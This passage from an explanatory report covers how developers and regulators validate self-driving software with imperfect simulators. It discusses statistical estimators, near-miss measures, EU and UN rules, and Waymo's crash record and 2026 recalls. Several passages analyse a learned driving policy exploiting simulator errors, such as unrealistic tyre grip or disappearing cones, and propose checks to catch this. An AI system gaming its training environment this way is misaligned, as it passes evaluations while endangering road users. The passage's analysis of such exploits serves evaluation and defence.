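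To keep the estimate unbiased, the paired and extra runs must also come from the same mix of conditions and use the same policy and simulator version. If engineers pick difficult scenes for the track and ordinary ones for the extra simulations, the bracket no longer averages zero. And if a policy exploits the simulator only in emergency stops, paired runs without an emergency stop will not reveal the exploit.

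### Guaranteed intervals and bets

SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), is stricter about uncertainty. It averages the simulated scores and adds the average difference between real and simulated scores on the paired runs, which amounts to fixing β at about 1. In return, the confidence interval is valid for any number of runs, as long as the score has known limits and the runs are a random sample.

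They question the intervals in *Sim2Val*, which rely on a variance estimated from few paired runs. If that estimate is too low, the interval is too narrow. They tested such intervals by comparing two simulations, so that they knew the true answer. Their results suggested that the intervals could miss the true answer more often with more simulated runs.

SureSim used 60 paired trials on a real robot arm that picked up toys and kitchen items. When real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, the width of the 90 per cent interval for the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from zero to one, and the researchers needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials. With a correlation of 0.59, they needed over 20 per cent fewer. In a third experiment, the correlation was −0.05 and simulation did not help. Fixing β at 1 can make the estimate worse. If real and simulated scores vary equally,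 simulation with β fixed at 1 helps only when the correlation is above 0.5.

These savings are much smaller than the sixfold saving at NVIDIA's intersections. They are probably a better guide to what happens when the outcome depends on contact and friction, although the experiments did not involve driving.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng, 2026) proposes using simulators to decide how much weight each real trial receives. Before each trial, a collection of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the running average, and the method places an imaginary bet on the prediction. The stake grows with the predicted difference and shrinks with the uncertainty. The estimate is an average of the real results, weighted by the stakes. Simulated results never enter the average directly, but the weighting can introduce bias, so the method improves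 on a plain average only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of that bias.

The running total of wins and losses is a check on whether the simulators have predictive value. If they have none, an initial stake of 1 has at most a 5 per cent chance of growing to 20 by the end of the test. Growth in the total is evidence that the bets contain information, though Chen and colleagues warn that it doesn't give the probability that the estimate has improved.

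The researchers tested the method on a robot arm that moved a bucket, using collections of made-up probability distributions unrelated to the robot. Most of the collections gave smaller errors than a plain average, but one that they had deliberately skewed did not. The 90 repetitions are weaker evidence than 90 independent tests would be, because they used overlapping sets of 30 trials from the same 119. The "true" answer also came from those 119 trials.

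The 3/*n* rule also limits all of these methods when they estimate crash rates. After *n* real miles without a crash, a method whose guarantee holds for any simulator cannot set an upper limit below 3/*n* crashes per mile. This is because a car might crash only in situations where the simulator shows no crash, and until its first real crash, its results would look the same as those of a car that never crashes. To get a lower limit, the developer has to assume something about the simulator, for example that it reproduces at least half of all real crashes, and defend that assumption with other evidence.

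### Near misses as stand-ins for crashes

Because crashes are rare, developers often count near misses. A common measure is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. Another is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. A policy that has one near miss per 1,000 miles will have about 100 in 100,000 miles, enough to measure the rate to within about 20 per cent.

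Near misses are also worth counting for their own sake. Liu and colleagues point out that cars that brake late for pedestrians unsettle other road users even if they never hit anyone.

An analyst can estimate the crash rate from near misses by measuring how quickly events become rarer as they become more severe, and extrapolating. Suppose a car needs to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared 100 times per million miles, and harder than 6 metres per second squared 10 times. It crashes whenever it would need to brake harder than 8. If the frequency falls off as steeply as a bell curve, the two counts imply 0.4 crashes per million miles. If it follows a power law, which falls more slowly, they imply 2. Both curves fit the two counts perfectly, but the power law predicts five times as many crashes.

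*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that simulated traffic consistently underestimated crash rates when the random part of the drivers' behaviour followed a bell curve. A version based on a power law matched real rates for both human drivers and self-driving cars.

The number of crashes per near miss can also differ between policies. Suppose policy A has 1,000 near misses per million miles and one in 1,000 becomes a crash, while policy B has 500 and one in 200 becomes a crash. Policy B has half as many near misses but crashes 2.5 times per million miles, compared with once for policy A. This could easily happen with self-driving cars. A policy with fast, precise control may pass close to other road users without much risk, whereas one that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake and may collide with them without having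 had any near misses before.

Liu and colleagues' results for Autoware show that small margins and crashes need not go together. When a vehicle in the next lane strayed into Autoware's lane, Autoware left what they class as an aggressively small margin in 51 per cent of runs but never crashed. When an oncoming vehicle turned left across its path, Autoware left no aggressively small margins in the approach but crashed in 56 per cent of runs. Someone who looked only at the margins in the runs without a crash would have worried about the wrong situation. The tests deliberately included difficult cases, so these percentages don't apply to normal traffic.

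Near misses may also be harder to simulate than ordinary driving. In *Sim2Val*'s nuPlan experiments, the correlation between the two kinds of simulation was only about 0.43 for whether the time to collision fell below one second at intersections. If developers tune a policy to reduce its simulated near misses, selection bias can lower the count without making the policy safer.

The stronger use of near misses is to test the simulator. A developer can compare how often the same policy has near misses of each severity on real roads and in simulation, which takes far fewer miles than comparing crashes. If near misses are half as frequent in simulation, there is little reason to trust the simulator's crash rate. If the rates agree down to a time to collision of one second, the simulator has passed a demanding test, but the developer still has to assume that it also models the final second before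 a crash accurately.

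## Simulation in safety cases and the record on public roads

Before putting driverless cars into service, a developer has to convince its own management, and in many places a regulator, that they are safe enough for a stated use. It usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. That evidence includes simulation results, and European law sets conditions for accepting them.

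### What EU law requires

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, available on EUR-Lex, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its third annex lists what a manufacturer must do before its simulated results count:

- explain what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where its limits lie, and justify the tolerated difference between simulated and real results
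- keep every simulator version that produced certification data, trace each result to its version and settings, and show that the people running the simulator are competent
- check the code for numerical and logical flaws, estimate the numerical errors, and search widely for settings at which the simulator becomes unstable or unrealistic
- find out which settings affect the results most, and calibrate those with particular care
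- compare the simulator with real measurements, in scenarios that cover as many of the intended driving conditions as possible
- work out how uncertain the simulated results are, and add safety margins where necessary

The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority has to assess the documents and may also run physical tests of the complete simulator.

This list includes most of the simulator checks described in earlier sections. But it treats the simulator as a measuring instrument, separate from the policy it measures, so each check needs an addition to catch an exploit.

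| EU requirement | Similar check | What would help it to catch an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of numerical error | Halving the time step | Repeating the trained policy's own drives |
| Sensitivity analysis | Changing friction, delays and other settings | A reference policy developed elsewhere |
| Comparison of different modelling approaches, where possible | Running a second simulator | A simulator that played no part in training or tuning |
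| Comparison with real measurements | Track tests and paired tests | The manoeuvres from the policy's best simulated runs |

Searching for unrealistic behaviour comes closest to searching for exploits, but an engineer who tries several thousand combinations of speed, friction and steering can easily miss an error that reinforcement learning would find over millions of drives.

The regulation doesn't specify how closely simulation must match reality. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explains in its guidance on Part 4 that simulators vary too much for anyone to set meaningful thresholds for all of them. This is reasonable, but it leaves manufacturers to propose and defend their own tolerances.

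The guidance recommends its steps but does not require them. It borrows a scale from NASA that grades each part of the evidence from 0 to 4. A simulator gets the top grade for validation only if all its outputs agree with the real system over that system's full range of operation. The JRC also wants manufacturers to state the range of conditions in which they have compared the simulator with reality, and how far their tests go beyond that range. An emergency stop on a wet road would often be outside it.

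### Training and testing in the same simulator

Part 4 does not require a manufacturer to say whether it trained or tuned the driving policy in the same simulator that supplies the evidence. The closest requirement is a "criticality assessment", which must consider how much simulated results influence the automated driving system. An assessor could take that to include training, since the reward used in training strongly influences a learned policy. The JRC interprets it more narrowly, as the influence of simulation on certification.

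The guidance also requires manufacturers to archive the simulator versions that support certification, but not those used only during development. Exploits arise during development when a policy is learned in simulation, so this exemption is sensible only if the simulator is used purely for measurement. If the manufacturer has discarded the version in which the policy trained, nobody can check which errors it shared with the version used for the test. Elsewhere, according to the guidance, simulated sensor data can help to "train and validate" perception software, but that sentence sets no condition on using one tool for both.

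The JRC recommends validating a simulator on different scenarios from those used to calibrate it. The same principle would apply to the driving policy if manufacturers also had to disclose which simulators they trained it in and how many versions they compared there, and to report results from a simulator they had used for neither training nor comparison.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left Part 4 unchanged. It mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, so that manufacturers can sell cars with this feature in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles approved under the EU's small-series scheme are still capped at 1,500 registrations per type each year, which at least limits the harm if an authority accepts a misleading simulation.

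### The UN regulation

The EU's approach follows work at UNECE, the United Nations' regional commission for Europe, whose vehicle forum also writes rules for many countries outside Europe. The forum considered UNECE's *Proposal for a New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving* in 2022 and endorsed further guidelines on safety requirements and testing in November 2024, according to UNECE's *ADS*. A separate United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems has its own annex on the credibility of simulators.

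The forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. They come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force, but according to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months. The other is a global technical regulation, under a treaty that includes the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each country is expected to start bringing such a regulation into national law and must tell the forum why if it cannot.

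Under the new rules, an automated car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must also submit a safety case and show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) states that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks.

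This gives assessors more room to ask about training, because they can challenge any step in a safety case, but they still have to know that the question matters. Draft guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors vary the tested scenarios to check whether the manufacturer's results are representative. That could reveal a policy tuned to particular scenes, but not one that exploits the simulator's physics.

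Some details were still under discussion in mid-2026. In June, UNECE's *ADS* (2026) proposed that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The guidance on evidence described in UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) still needed refinement. How closely assessors examine a policy's training will probably depend on such documents as much as on the regulation itself. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, regards the rules as the start of a framework that will need continued refinement.

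### How Waymo combines simulation with real driving

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith, Ludwick and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo decides that its software is ready. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar, Schnelle and colleagues, 2023) sets out the company's safety case more formally. The main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and the supporting argument covers the vehicle and its hardware, how the software drives, and how the service is run.

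Simulation matters most for the second of these. Engineers stage conflicts on closed courses, such as a car pulling out in front of the tested vehicle, and test many more in simulation. They compare the results with a model of a sober human driver who never looks away from the danger. Waymo also tests new software on public roads with a trained safety driver at the wheel. When the driver takes over, engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise.

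Combining simulation with closed-course tests and supervised road driving gives stronger evidence than simulation alone. A policy that relies on simulated tyres with too much grip may stop too late on the closed course, and one that relies on traffic that always yields may repeatedly force the safety driver to take over. But errors that matter only in rare emergencies can still go undetected, because closed courses allow relatively few runs and safety drivers intervene before most emergencies develop. Because managers approve a release on all the evidence together, we can't tell from their decision how well simulation alone would have predicted behaviour on the road.

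### Counting collisions that safety drivers prevented

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel, Victor and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, of which only 65,000 were driverless. In the rest, a safety driver could intervene, so counting only real collisions would have made the software look safer than it was.

Schwall and colleagues therefore added the collisions that would probably have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over. Each simulation starts from the recorded situation at the takeover and computes what would have happened with the software still in control. This gave 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. None would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. In eight, an airbag in one of the vehicles went off or probably would have.

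Counting only real contacts gives a rate of about 3 per million miles, and adding the simulated ones raises it to about 7.7. Waymo deserves credit for publishing the higher figure, but more than 60 per cent of the contacts in it were simulated. If the simulator missed half of the contacts that the safety drivers prevented, the true total would be 76 instead of 47.

Such a simulation is more trustworthy than one invented from scratch, because everything up to the takeover really happened and the simulated part is usually short. Its accuracy still depends on the software behaving in the simulator as it would have in the car, and on the simulated brakes and tyres being right, often in a hard stop. If the simulated car leaves the recorded path, its sensor data also has to change correctly.

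The hardest assumption is how other road users would have reacted to the software. After a takeover, the recording only shows how they reacted to the safety driver, so a model has to supply their reactions. Suppose the tested car pulls into a lane 20 metres ahead of another car that is going 10 metres per second faster. If the other driver starts braking after one second, 10 metres remain and braking at 5 metres per second squared prevents a collision. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds, only 5 metres remain, and even with full braking on dry asphalt the cars collide at a relative speed of about 17 km/h. A half-second change in the assumed reaction time can therefore determine whether the simulation produces a collision.

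The method also leaves out indirect effects. A safety driver who takes over early prevents later situations as well as the immediate one, and the simulation usually ends before the later ones would have developed.

Developers can test these assumptions on drives without a takeover. As with learned simulators, they can start the simulator shortly before a real contact or near miss and compare the simulated outcome with the recording. This is less demanding than a full paired test, but it checks the simulator in unstaged traffic.

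### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has since driven far enough without safety drivers to measure injury crashes directly. Its latest comparison, reported in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, covers 271 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco to the end of June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. They were also involved in 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 93 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians.

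Waymo researchers used this method in an earlier comparison covering 56.7 million miles (Kusano et al., 2025). They divided the number of crashes that police recorded in Waymo's operating areas by the miles that people drove there, which gave a human crash rate. Because some streets are more dangerous than others, they adjusted this rate towards the places where the robotaxis drive most. They then compared it with Waymo's own rate, which comes from the crash reports that companies with automated vehicles must file with the federal government.

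If the reduction of 841 crashes is 82 per cent of the human total, that total is about 1,025, and Waymo's cars were in about 185 crashes. That number is large enough for a fairly precise estimate of the reduction, with a 95 per cent interval of about 79 to 85 per cent if crashes occur at random and the human rate is correct.

The human crash rate is less certain, because many crashes are never reported to the police. Carscoops says about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, and infers that robotaxis are probably even safer than the figures suggest. That follows only if the human rate doesn't already allow for unreported crashes, and the 2025 comparison did correct for them in its injury-crash rate. If the 82 per cent reduction includes that correction, it would be about 74 per cent without it. If not, the correction would raise it to about 88 per cent. Waymo's crash rate is well below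 the human rate either way, and the human rate would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the difference.

A more serious objection is that the cars are compared with the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars with worn tyres. It is a fair baseline for asking whether robotaxis have reduced injuries on these streets, but a low standard for a car that should drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Company employees also produce the comparison, although outsiders can check much of it because the crash reports are public.

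The figures are also weak evidence about deaths. Philip Koopman, an American specialist in automated-vehicle safety, has long argued that it is too early to conclude that these vehicles kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of driving would result in only about three deaths.

### Closed lanes and police signals

A car can drive dangerously without appearing in crash statistics. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents, in closed freeway lanes, between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a robotaxi briefly drove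 onto the shoulder to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. In November it issued two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem with new software before it filed that recall. Its remedy for the closed-lane problem, for now, is to keep the cars off freeways.

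Waymo says the incidents in closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't affect the comparison with human drivers. But eleven incidents are too few to show that entering a closed lane is harmless. If 24 per cent of such incidents led to a collision, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in eleven.

The cause of the incidents matters more than their number when judging Waymo's simulator. The policy may have exploited a simulator error, the simulator may have had an error the policy had not learned to exploit, or the tests may not have included such situations. The reported facts fit all three explanations. The date, location and remedy are enough for a recall, which is meant to remove a hazard, but tracing the cause to a simulator also requires the developer's test records.

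Waymo could investigate by reconstructing each incident in the simulator version it used to approve the release, then running the same policy from a few seconds before the error.

| What the simulated car does | Did the original tests include similar closures? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the closed lane | No | The situation was missing from the tests |
| Enters the closed lane | Yes, and the car passed | The scoring rule accepted bad driving |
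| Enters the closed lane | Yes, and the car failed | Waymo knew of the weakness and released the software anyway |
| Stays out | Yes or no | The simulator gets something wrong |

If the simulated car stays out of the closed lane, Waymo could look for an exploit by running a reference policy in paired tests of the same scenes. Waymo also needs to check the reconstruction. If it leaves out half the traffic cones, the simulated car may enter the lane because the lane no longer looks closed.

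An exploit seems the least likely of the three explanations for the failures at closed lanes, though possible. In a learned simulator, for example, cones might disappear as a car approaches, and training would then teach the policy that it can drive through them. A simpler explanation is that real closures vary in more ways than the tests covered. But Waymo knew after the June recall that closures were a problem, and it presumably tested its changes before putting the cars back into such situations. The later failures therefore suggest that those tests covered too narrow a range of closures or simulated them unrealistically.

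Police signals are harder to simulate. Many traffic models, including those in Waymo's public challenge, represent a person as a box with a position and a direction. Such a model omits an officer's raised hand, so the policy cannot respond to it. A simulator that also generates camera images could show the gesture, but the developer would have to check that the policy responds to it as it does to a real one. If such scenes were missing or unrealistic, a policy that had not learned to stay stopped for an officer could still get a perfect score without any exploit.

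### Why a good record doesn't validate the simulator

Waymo tests heavily in simulation, and its cars have few injury crashes. If simulation had badly misled Waymo about ordinary driving, and no other test had caught the mistake, the cars would probably have crashed much more often. But the low number of injury crashes is not enough to show that the simulator is accurate.

But other tests may have caught many simulator errors. Suppose ten software versions pass in simulation, and road tests with safety drivers then show that three of them are dangerous. The developer releases only the other seven, which all drive well. Anyone who looked only at the public record would conclude that the simulator was always right, though it wrongly passed three of the ten versions. Those errors would appear only in the developer's records of rejected versions.

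A simulator can also predict far too few crashes for a car that is still much safer than human drivers. If Waymo's simulator had predicted 94 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, the actual reduction of 82 per cent would mean three times as many crashes as predicted. The company then shouldn't trust the simulator for the next release, even though the car's public record would be excellent.

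Predicted and actual crash rates could match exactly by coincidence, if the simulation produced too many rear-end collisions and correspondingly too few collisions with pedestrians. The company also sets rules for where and when its robotaxis drive, and changes them after incidents, as it did with freeways. A low crash rate is partly a result of these decisions.

### What an advance prediction would need to contain

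A company could settle much of this by publishing its simulator's predictions before a release and comparing them with what happens, but few do. EU law comes close to requiring it. The text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to report every year to the authority that approved the vehicle and demonstrate that there are no inconsistencies with the safety performance assessed before launch. But these reports do not go to the public, and the rule does not say that the earlier assessment must include a numerical prediction. If a manufacturer predicted only that its car would be "safe", almost any record would be consistent with that prediction.

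To be a fair test of the simulator, a published prediction would need at least the following:

- the date, and the exact versions of the driving policy and the simulator
- the cities, roads, weather and hours of operation it applies to, and the expected mileage
- a definition of each event it predicts, so that nobody can reclassify a crash afterwards
- a predicted rate for each kind of event, with a range
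- the simulator's own figure, separate from any later adjustment based on road tests
- how much the policy trained in that simulator, and how many versions the company compared there
- the result that would count as a failure of the simulator

The fifth item matters because engineers who know the fleet's crash rate can easily correct a bad simulation. If last year's cars had 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, anyone could predict about the same for this year without a simulator. A simulator should get credit only if it beats that forecast, for example by correctly predicting that a new version will halve collisions at junctions but increase them during lane changes.

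Testing a simulator only on its predictions of injury crashes would take too long. At Waymo's average rate, a new version of the software would have about seven injury crashes in its first 10 million miles, but chance could easily produce anything from two to twelve. If a simulator predicted half the true rate, the error would often go unnoticed. After 100 million miles, there would be about 68 crashes where that simulator had predicted 34, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. But by then the company would probably have replaced the software several times.

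The prediction should therefore include more frequent events, such as hard braking, near misses of different severity, and requests for help from remote staff, as well as mistakes that rarely cause a crash. For closed lanes, a company could predict how many its cars will encounter per million freeway miles and how many they will enter. If, in September, Waymo had published a figure near zero for closed lanes entered, its own incident reports would have contradicted it within weeks, even if no one had been hurt.

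Software updates complicate the comparison, because the company cannot leave a dangerous version on the road just to complete a test. When it replaces a version, it can end that version's prediction, publish the result up to that date and make a new prediction for the next version. It also has to keep failed predictions public. If it made twenty predictions and showed only the five that came true, its simulator would look accurate because of selection, much as the best of many policies looks safe.
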